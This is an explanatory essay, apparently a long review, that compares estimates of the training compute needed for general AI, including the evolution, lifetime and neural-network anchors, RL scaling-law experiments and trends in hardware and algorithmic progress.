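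Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, and intelligence is only one way to do that. It often places heavy demands on the animal, because larger brains use more energy and may take longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from being able to learn. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of the selection went into other things, such as the ongoing co-evolution of immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring, because the process has no record of earlier failures.

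Engineers could avoid much of this waste. They could score each candidate only on its ability to learn and solve problems, and end each test as soon as the result was clear. They could also use a curriculum, in which tests start easy and gradually get harder. This would help the search get past points where no small change brings improvement.

Engineers could also choose the size of the population, which in nature depends on things like the food supply. For example, a million animals with brains that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^21 FLOP/s in total. That is 10,000 times less than the 10^25 for all nervous systems on Earth, and would reduce the evolution anchor to 10^37 FLOP. But this reduction is possible only if a simple artificial environment can replace all the predators, prey and other species that shaped those animals.

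Shulman and Bostrom say the total saving "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" and that they have no good basis for choosing. Reducing 10^41 FLOP by these amounts gives 10^36, 10^31 and 10^16 FLOP. The last is less than the upper estimate of 4 × 10^16 FLOP for teaching the humanoid to walk in 2017, and general competence surely takes more computation than walking across a flat surface. So a saving of 25 orders of magnitude is not credible if the starting point is 10^41.

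A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude makes more sense from the upper end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Their most detailed model of a neuron gives a total of about 4 × 10^51 FLOP, which the reduction would bring down to 4 × 10^26. But much of that reduction would probably come from leaving out biological detail, which the estimate of 10^41 already omits. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that anyone could reduce the total enough to make a rerun of evolution practical.

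Better search methods measurably reduce the computation needed for small tasks. On MNIST, for example, using the exact gradient instead of ES reduced it by up to three orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Marius Hobbhahn, who considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would reduce the weight of the evolution anchor in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3%. But nobody has measured the savings for anything close to the whole evolutionary path from worms to humans.

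### Letting a search design the learner

Jeff Clune, then at Uber, proposed a way to engineer a more efficient version of evolution in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms". He called the usual approach to AI the manual path. Researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and will eventually have to combine them all into one system. Clune doubted that this would be easy, since there may be a great many building blocks and they may interact in complicated ways. He proposed an algorithm that would learn as much of the design as possible, in three areas that he called pillars:

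- the architecture, meaning how the parts of the neural network connect;
- the learning algorithm, meaning the rule by which the network changes with experience;
- the environments in which the agents learn, which the system would generate itself.

Clune's main evidence was a trend in machine learning for learned components to replace hand-designed ones. For example, computers once recognised images using features that people had designed, and learned features later replaced them. Clune expected the same to happen to architectures, learning rules and training tasks. He treated evolution on Earth as proof that his approach can work, but he didn't claim that it would be faster than the manual path. He thought that either could produce general AI first, and that researchers were neglecting his approach.

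Clune and his colleagues at Uber had already built POET, a small example of generated environments. It creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a walker on each course with ES. If a walker does better on another course than that course's current walker, POET copies it there. Walkers that had practised on other courses solved some that ES could not learn from scratch, which supports Shulman and Bostrom's point about curricula. But the courses differed only in features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so they were far simpler than an environment that would reward language or planning.

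Searching for a learning algorithm also has a cost that training one policy does not. To score a candidate rule, the system has to let an agent learn with it, so

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{candidates tested} \times \text{FLOP to train with each candidate}$$

If training with one candidate learning algorithm takes 10^24 FLOP, testing a million takes 10^30. Short tests and a good choice of candidates would reduce the total, but a search over learning algorithms multiplies the compute needed for a single training run.

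### Writing the learner by hand

Steven Byrnes thinks people will skip most of that search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds. In nature, the outer algorithm is evolution and the inner one is the brain. He expects engineers to write the inner algorithm themselves, though he accepts that they may use automated search to tune a few settings. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to source code, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and engineers take the place of evolution.

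He argues partly from precedent. The people who built the first aeroplanes studied birds but did not breed generations of flying machines. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms, such as PPO, rather than finding them by automated search.

Byrnes also thinks that automated search is poorly suited to finding learning algorithms. Search works best when the product takes little computing power to run, so that the computer can test it millions of times, and is too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, but a learning algorithm can take weeks to run on a large cluster and works by a few fairly simple principles. The human genome supports the point about simplicity, since it holds less than a gigabyte. That is far too little to store what an adult knows, so Byrnes concludes that people acquire almost all their knowledge by learning.

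The time per test would be a problem even with unlimited hardware. If each candidate has to learn common sense from scratch, Byrnes expects a test to take weeks or months at least. At one month per round, a search could complete only 120 rounds in ten years. More machines could test more candidates per round, but they couldn't shorten the rounds. He doubts that engineers would wait that long without examining the results and improving the algorithm themselves.

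A learner found by such a search might also run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, so if the learner needs a memory, the search may have to build one out of matrix multiplications, while a programmer would use the computer's own memory. Byrnes thinks this could make the learner slower by orders of magnitude.

If Byrnes is right, evolution's total has little to do with how much computing power engineers will actually use. But this doesn't refute the upper bound, because engineers could still fall back on search if people couldn't design a good enough learner. Byrnes acknowledges that someone could make that argument, though he doesn't believe it.

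Language models are the most obvious counterexample to Byrnes's view. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) can pick up a simple new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Nobody wrote the procedure it uses to do this, which emerged from training. Byrnes answers that GPT-3 can't keep expanding its knowledge in this way, partly because its input has a limited length. He also argues that the more a model already knows, the less it gains in training from learning to learn. Still, he considers this probably the weakest part of his case. Later models accept much longer inputs, which weakens the point about length but doesn't remove the limit.

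His claim about precedent is also less secure than it was in 2021, when he knew of no automated search that had produced a state-of-the-art learning algorithm. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the experience of many agents in many environments to find a new RL rule. The rule beat existing hand-designed rules on Atari games and did well on tasks the search had not used. People still designed the networks and the general form of the rule, so the search was much more constrained than evolution.

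The result also shows a way to avoid the long tests. The search tested rules on games that an agent can learn fairly quickly, and the winning rule then worked on other tasks. Nobody has shown that a rule chosen on such short tests would also let an agent acquire the kind of knowledge that takes a person years to learn.

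## What would training need if it did not repeat evolution?

If Carlsmith's estimate of the computing speed needed to match a human brain is right, a computer could match the brain's first 30 years of work with about 10^24 FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. People acquire most of what they know during their own lives, so engineers who started with something as good as a newborn's brain might need far less computation than evolution used. How much less depends on how efficiently the machine learns and how soon it gets feedback on its performance.

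### The brain's speed

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes mainly from counting signals between neurons:

1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. The low figure covers simple models, and the high one leaves room for complications.
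4. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. Carlsmith guesses that learning and the brain's other chemical signals wouldn't add much, though he is less sure about learning.

Carlsmith's other methods give less precise results. One is to estimate the computation needed to match the retina and scale it up to the whole brain. Counting only edge and motion detection gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second. The retina does more than that, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its output gives 10^16 to 10^20. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match the brain.

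These figures apply only if somebody already has the right software. In 2020, ten graphics processors costing about $10,000 each had a combined peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, so running such software might have been cheap. Engineers would get the software by training a network, which means running it for a very long time.

### One lifetime of learning

At 10^15 FLOP per second, thirty years (about 10^9 seconds) comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, based her lifetime anchor on this total. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That is close to general competence but not the same thing.) She multiplied the total by about 1,000 because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. She also ruled out totals so low that some company would probably have succeeded already,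 which left a median of about 10^28 FLOP.

Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), quotes two of her reasons for the factor of 1,000. The first is that many models already train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. The second is that human technology usually takes 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as its natural counterpart, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

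Byrnes thinks the comparison with other technology counts the same inefficiency twice. At the efficiency he assumes for existing chips, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts, while a brain draws about 20 watts. The estimate therefore already includes a 10,000-fold disadvantage. Multiplying by a further 1,000 for human engineering would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense.

He would even put the factor below 1. A laptop multiplies two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Likewise, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

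The double-counting objection seems right, but it doesn't address the point about data. Byrnes replies to that point that a brain-like algorithm would learn from as little data as a brain does. He assumes for the sake of argument that such an algorithm exists, that it differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, and that people will work it out. People may do so, but that would not show that ES or RL could train today's kind of network with 10^24 FLOP.

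*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives a rough measurement for RL on such networks. It estimates how much practice an infinitely large network would need on a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. A person could reach the same level with 100 to 1,000 times less practice, and with about 10,000 times less on StarPilot, a simple shooting game. These figures exaggerate the gap because people already know how to see and play games, but a factor of 1,000 is not obviously too pessimistic for RL from scratch.

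Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, reasoning that if it were right, companies could probably have trained transformative AI already for between $30 million and $1 billion. Byrnes replies that companies could not have spent that money on an algorithm nobody had discovered.

### Brain-sized networks

Cotra put most of her weight on three neural network anchors. For these she assumed a network of the usual kind, about as large as a brain, and estimated how much experience it would need:

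$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- F is the computation per subjective second, the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Her central value is 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, because she expected artificial networks to be less efficient.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse.
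- P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of such horizons the model must experience. Cotra took K and α from studies of how the need for data grows with network size.

To estimate P, she started from existing networks, which typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. At human speed they might produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second, so they would perform 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second per parameter. She settled on about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly the number of synapses in the brain.

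The genome anchor uses the same F but a much smaller P. Since the human genome is enough to specify a brain that can learn, Cotra considered a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. But nobody knows how to build such a model. With under 10^9 parameters and 10^16 FLOP per second, it would have to perform more than 10^7 FLOP per second for each parameter, at least 10,000 times more than ordinary networks do.

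Dividing each of Cotra's 2020 medians by 10^16 shows roughly how much experience it pays for.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Total experience | Experience per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 30 million years | 3 seconds |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10 billion years | over 10 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 100 billion years | 3 hours |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 300 trillion years | 1 year |

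Many copies of the model would gather this experience in parallel, so a run would not have to last that long. The three neural network anchors describe a network of the same size and differ by seven orders of magnitude only because their horizon lengths differ.

### One signal a second or one a month

Suppose a brain-sized network that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second needs 10^15 useful signals about how well it is doing, or about three per parameter. If it gets one signal per second of experience, training takes 10^16 × 1 × 10^15 = 10^31 FLOP. If the same network gets one signal a month, it must run for 2.6 million seconds per signal, so the same number of signals takes 2.6 million times as much computation, or 2.6 × 10^37 FLOP.

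Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. That range alone changes the total by about eight orders of magnitude. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found the horizon length the most contentious part of her analysis, and that some thought she had made the horizons too long.

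They argue that long tasks often consist of short ones. A model could practise writing a good next sentence for a partly finished essay. If it gets good at that, it can write a whole essay without training on whole essays. Cotra gives the example of an agent that answers customer service calls. A call lasts minutes, but much of what the agent must learn is how to produce sensible English, and each word can provide a training signal for that.

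However, some abilities may not break down in this way. Natural selection depended on whether our ancestors survived and had children, so it may have favoured abilities whose benefits appear only over years. If transformative AI needs those abilities, training might have to use similarly long horizons.

Breaking a task into short pieces is harder for a network that learns purely by trial and error. Training on human essays can score a model's next sentence against the one a person wrote. In RL from scratch, somebody has to supply a reward for each sentence that is higher when the sentence leads to a good essay. Rewarding distance covered at each step works for walking, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether the first week of a research project went well. If the only reward comes when the project ends, the horizon is the length of the project.

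ES produces a score only after a whole episode, so each score for a month-long episode requires a month of computation. In RL, a critic can help by predicting the final result early, but it must first learn to do so from the same late rewards.

Long horizons also limit how quickly training can finish. At human speed, 1,000 successive updates, each based on month-long episodes, would take 83 years, however many copies ran in parallel. To finish in a month, the model and its environment would have to run 1,000 times faster. Cotra accepted that a long-horizon run would need such speeds, which rules out practice on real robots.

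### What RL experiments show about scaling

Hilton and colleagues set out to measure how RL scales with model size and experience. Game scores are an awkward measure for this. In StarPilot, learning to aim and dodge well enough to score 5 or 10 takes some skill, but getting from there to 15 or 20 takes little more. They therefore defined intrinsic performance as the least training compute with which a model of any size reaches a given score. This quantity, I, closely followed a power law:

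$$\frac{1}{I^{w}} = \left(\frac{A}{N}\right)^{u} + \left(\frac{B}{E}\right)^{v}$$

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of experience, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The first term on the right is the loss from too small a model, and the second is the loss from too little experience. For a training budget C, the best model size grows in proportion to C^x, where x = 1/(1 + u/v).

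They trained agents with PPO and a closely related method on three games from the Procgen collection, on Dota 2, and on a version of MNIST in which an agent earns a reward for each digit it labels correctly. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments at Google DeepMind with A2C, another policy gradient method. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, and measured model size in FLOP per observation.

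The last column of the table shows what each exponent would imply if it held for a model 300,000 times larger, such as one with 3 × 10^14 parameters instead of 10^9.

| Task | Exponent x | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST as an RL task | 0.66 to 0.80 | 10^7 to 10^8 |
| Dota 2 | about 0.76 | 10^7 |
| Three Procgen games | 0.40 to 0.65 | 10^8 to 10^14 |
| StarPilot (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.44 | 10^12 |
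| Craftax (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.43 | 10^13 |
| Language modelling, for comparison | about 0.50 | 10^11 |

A modest difference in the exponent can change the answer by several orders of magnitude, and the exponents are uncertain. Hilton and colleagues estimated them from snapshots of each run instead of doing a separate run for each compute budget, which can distort the estimates. They think careful measurement might give an exponent of 0.5 for every task, but consider their results inconclusive.

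Tasks differ more clearly in how much training they need. To use compute most efficiently, a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on MNIST, although the scaling exponents were similar. Hilton and colleagues suspect that horizon length explains much of the gap in training.

They tested the effect of horizon length on MNIST, where they could vary it artificially. With a horizon of 1, the algorithm credits each reward only to the guess that earned it. With a horizon of 256, it also spreads the credit over hundreds of earlier guesses that had nothing to do with it, and the agent needs more experience to average out that noise. The experience needed to get 99% of the digits right closely followed a straight line:

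$$\text{experience needed} = a + b \times \text{horizon}$$

If a were a million steps and b were 10,000, to use invented numbers, raising the horizon from 1 to 10 would add only 9% to the experience needed. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 would multiply the experience by about nine, because the fixed part, a, would hardly matter at that length. So Cotra's assumption that experience grows in proportion to the horizon holds for long enough horizons, but it may exaggerate the horizon's effect on tasks that are hard for other reasons. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether realistic tasks have horizons long enough to make the fixed part negligible.

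This experiment leaves out much of what makes late rewards difficult. Each digit is independent of the last, so the agent never has to discover a long sequence of actions before it gets any reward. The effect of the horizon could be larger in tasks that require this. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the experiment's result to support adjusting the length of a language-model agent's tasks to its current ability.

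Zheng and colleagues tested their predictions at larger scales than those used to fit them. They ranked agents with Elo ratings, as in chess, by comparing two agents' scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 points, enough for an agent to beat one trained with a tenth of the compute about four times in five. A run of 10^19 FLOP fell about 80 points short of the prediction in both games. It still set a record on Craftax, with 54.0% of the maximum score compared with 20.6% before, though it used 135 billion observations compared with the previous record holder's 4 billion.

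The trend in Craftax was smooth overall, but between about 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP, a smaller model overtook a larger one before falling behind again. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents stopped fighting enemies once they learned to enter the dungeon. Replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from training on more data for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law holds for every RL task.

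We can't use these laws to estimate the total compute needed for general competence. An Elo rating measures an agent against other agents on the same game, but no rating in Craftax corresponds to being able to do most of what people can. The largest run also used 12 orders of magnitude less compute than Cotra's short-horizon median.

### A trillion times more computing

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, approached the problem from the other end. (OOM stands for order of magnitude.) He imagined that computers had become 10^12 times faster in 2016, with memory to match, and asked what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 using only the ideas of the time. The largest projects of that period used about 10^23 FLOP, so they would have had 10^35. He described five:

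- **OmegaStar** is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It trains on some 30,000 video games, for about 10^34 FLOP, and also learns to predict text and video.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** begins with a language model of 10^17 parameters. People combine many calls to it into 50,000 competing agents, and 50,000 generations of artificial evolution then select the best.
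- **Crystal Nights** repeats natural evolution in a simulated world.
- **Skunkworks** uses evolutionary search to improve engineering designs, testing them in more detailed simulations that use a million times more computation than engineers' existing ones.
- **Neuromorph** simulates a brain with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, filling in whatever a brain scan can't show. A year of simulated life takes about 10^25 FLOP, which leaves enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

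By Cotra's estimate, Crystal Nights would need 10^41 FLOP, a million times the budget. Kokotajlo hoped to reduce this a millionfold by starting with large-brained land animals, removing the disadvantages of having a big brain, and breeding directly for intelligence. For example, the simulated world could contain monoliths that dispense food to animals that solve puzzles. A millionfold reduction is near the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

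Kokotajlo put the chance that at least one such project would produce transformative AI at 90%. Cotra's overall median was about 10^35 FLOP, which corresponds to 50%. He argued that this disagreement mattered more than any other he had with her report, and that moving from 50% to 80% would bring the median date forward by about ten years. (Her dates also depend on how fast computing power grows, which she underestimated according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*)

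One reviewer of the post objected that its examples describe each project's inputs but leave readers to imagine the results. With GPT-3's training budget, researchers could already have run a small version of Amp for about 1,600 generations. Nobody had done so, and nobody could say what it would achieve, so it is hard to know what to expect from 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the results, but said his main aim was to identify the disagreement.

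Another critic proposed a cheap test of Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly $3 of computing at the time. The critic asked why nobody had produced a convincing worm if the method works for people. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to imitate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, while a human brain has too many neurons for that. He considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed, but still gave it better than even odds.

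After these discussions he lowered his answer to 80%, allowing for the possibility that larger language models would stop improving and that long horizons would turn out to be unavoidable. The worm objection seems the most serious for projects that rely on evolutionary search, because it describes a case where computing power was already plentiful but researchers didn't know what to simulate or how to score it.

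### The estimates compared

The percentages for Cotra are the weights she gave to each anchor.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Main assumption | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 or less | People discover the brain's learning algorithm, and chips run it efficiently | Byrnes, who calls it plausible if such an algorithm exists |
| 10^28 | Machines learn as people do, but about 1,000 times less efficiently | Cotra, 5% |
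| 10^31 | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | Cotra, 15%; some of her reviewers also favour short horizons, according to Karnofsky |
| 3 × 10^33 | A model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, but learns from slow feedback | Cotra, as one possibility; Byrnes doubts that it is useful |
| 3 × 10^34 | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback after minutes to hours | Cotra, 30%, her largest weight |
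| 10^35 or less | The ideas of 2020 are enough if researchers scale them up | Kokotajlo, 90% and later 80% |
| 10^38 | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback only after months or years | Cotra, 20% |
| 10^41 | Training has to match the computation of all nervous systems in history | Cotra, 10%; Karnofsky considers it very conservative |

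## How have hardware and algorithmic gains compared with projections?

How soon any of these totals becomes affordable depends on four rates: how fast chips get cheaper for the work they do, how fast developers increase their spending on them, how fast training runs lengthen, and how fast algorithms improve. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Together, the four rates determine the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year:

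$$\text{effective compute} = \text{value of chips} \times \frac{\text{FLOP/s}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{training time} \times \text{algorithmic gain}$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated page of estimates, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models (the largest of their time) at a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The cost of a training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Part of that increase comes from longer runs, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so the value of the chips in use at one time must have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

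| Factor | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4 times | 6.8 years |
| Value of the chips in use at one time | about 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Physical training compute (the three above) | about 5 times | 1.4 years |
| Algorithms | about 3 times, but disputed | 2.1 years |

The first three rates multiply to 5.2, close to the measured 5, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. Higher spending has contributed more to the growth in physical compute than better chips and longer runs combined.

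Runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and considers longer ones uneconomic. A simple model gives a similar limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and has to settle on chips and algorithms when the run starts. Starting L years before the deadline gives L years of training, but with chips and algorithms that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is their combined growth rate. The effective compute is then proportional to

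$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is largest when L = 1/g. If chips improve 1.49 times a year and algorithms 3 times, g is ln(1.49 × 3), or about 1.5, and the best length is eight months. Once runs stop lengthening, physical compute would grow about 3.7 times a year unless developers added chips faster.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Training compute can still grow 5 times a year if runs last longer and use a larger share of the world's chips, but both have limits.

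### Projections of hardware and spending

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom took the price-performance of commodity computers to have historically grown tenfold every 6.7 years, or about 1.41 times a year. AI chips have improved slightly faster. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which over nine years is a tenfold gain every 5.7 years. However, a projection of price-performance alone leaves out growth in budgets.

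That growth became obvious in 2018, when OpenAI published an analysis called *AI and Compute*. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017. They were doubling every 3.5 months, which is about a factor of ten every year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could pay for this:

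1. Computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.
3. The richest technology companies might spend up to $20 billion on one run, roughly a year's research budget. The trend would reach that in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
4. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national income, as it did on the atomic bomb. That would allow five or six years.
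5. Specialised chips that made computing a further 1,000 times cheaper would add three or four years.

So the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years. Carey called these figures upper bounds because developers could lose interest before they ran out of money. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology.

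Carey was right that growth in training compute would slow, and the slowdown came early. Since 2020, training compute has grown about half as fast per year as it did up to 2017. If the old trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest training run in mid-2025 would have used about 10^31 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 that summer, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 30,000 times less.

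Carey also named milestones that the trend might pass. One was the computation needed to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of a human brain for 18 years, about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. On the old trend, the largest run would have passed this by the beginning of 2022, but Grok 4 only came close to it in 2025. Carey argued that such a run should produce something able to solve a similar range of problems to an 18-year-old, if the algorithm learned as efficiently as a person. That efficiency was always harder to achieve than the amount of computation. Carey expected a simulation of the brain's evolution to remain out of reach for decades.

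### What Cotra expected from algorithms

Cotra's 2020 forecast combined the compute requirements of her biological anchors with projections of all the rates except the length of training runs. She wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main evidence was a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year.

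She assumed slower progress for transformative AI than for narrow benchmarks, because researchers can work directly on reducing the compute a benchmark needs, but nobody could measure how much transformative AI needed. Halving that compute might also require progress in several areas, such as vision, language and movement. She also put a cap on the total gain by 2100.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Cap on the total gain | Years to reach the cap at 3 times a year |
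|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times | 4 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 100 times | 4 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times | 6 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times | 6 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times | 8 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times | 10 |

These halving times correspond to improvements of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. If algorithms have improved threefold each year since 2020, the rate used in the last column, they reached the two lowest caps in 2024 and the next two in 2026.

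*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, compares the forecast with what happened. Alexander draws on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The actual rates come from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 times (implied by the other two) | 3.6 times |
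| Algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over five years, the expected growth of 3.6 times a year compounds to about 600 times, and the actual growth of 10.7 times a year compounds to about 140,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. The expected rate is uncertain, because Crox gives 2.5 times a year for Davidson's original model. That figure makes the error larger and reduces the algorithms' share to a little over half. Since the comparison, Epoch AI has also raised its estimate of growth in physical compute to 5 times a year, which would bring the actual growth in effective compute to about 15 times a year.

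Cotra's caution explains only part of the error on algorithms. If she had used the rate for image classifiers unchanged, she would have expected efficiency to improve by a factor of 1.7 a year, still far below 3. Alexander blames the choice of task. He argues that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while frontier systems still had room for many.

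Crox also reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 for artificial general intelligence, instead of the early 2040s, when he uses Epoch AI's growth rates and a lower estimate of the compute required. He cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. The faster growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, so a large part of the change came from the lower compute estimate, which is much harder to check than a growth rate.

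By 2025, training compute adjusted for algorithmic gains had passed the median requirement under Cotra's lifetime anchor, but nobody had transformative AI. Training Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Five years of algorithmic gains at 3 times a year multiply that by 243, making it equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or ten times the median. Either that median was too low, or gains measured on language models don't carry over to the kind of learning the anchor describes.

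Alexander thinks progress has also excluded the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. This confuses the length of a task with Cotra's horizon length, which for a language model in pretraining is about one word. If such a model can then complete tasks that take hours, that is some evidence that short training horizons are enough for longer tasks. (He also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41.)

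### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Even the figure of 3 times a year is disputed. A later estimate from Epoch AI is about 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argues for 16 to 60. Over five years, 3 times a year compounds to about 240, 6 times to about 7,800, 16 times to about a million and 60 times to nearly 800 million. Uncertainty about this rate can therefore matter more than the growth in physical compute, which at 5 times a year was about 3,000-fold over the same period.

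Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and finding how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years, and the estimate depends on the level they choose. On the ImageNet image collection, the compute needed to match the accuracy of the classifier AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. In a public competition to train a classifier to a set accuracy on the same collection, the dollar cost fell by a factor of 88 or 184, depending on the starting entry, in less than one year. The competition directly rewarded cheap training, which hardly anyone had tried to achieve before.

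The computing power that a better algorithm saves can also depend on the size of the run. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level and a new one needs only C^0.9. The new method saves a factor of 10 on a task that took 10^10 FLOP, a factor of 100 on one that took 10^20, and a factor of 1,000 on one that took 10^30. If real improvements behave like this, no single multiplier can describe the gain from better algorithms, and small experiments will underestimate the gain for large runs.

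A developer who wants to match last year's best model can also train on text from a stronger model, which the first developer to reach that level could not do. This greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up, without an equal reduction for setting a new record. Estimates based on how quickly small models catch up with older large ones therefore tend to exceed the rate of progress at the frontier.

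The rate at which prices fall varies with the task too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a frontier language model fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Epoch AI reports annual falls by factors of 9 to 900 for individual milestones. These are prices for using a trained model, so they don't measure training compute, and they also reflect cheaper chips and changes in profit margins. Dividing Gundlach and colleagues' range by the 1.49-fold annual gain in chips leaves a factor of about 3 to 7 a year for everything else.

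### Which gains help an agent that learns from scratch?

Cheaper AI chips help any method that runs on them, including RL if its simulator can use them. The growth in spending applies less directly to RL. AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, learned Go by RL from scratch, without human games, but the fivefold annual growth since 2020 describes language models. That growth is a guide to future spending on RL from scratch only if companies come to expect similar returns from it.

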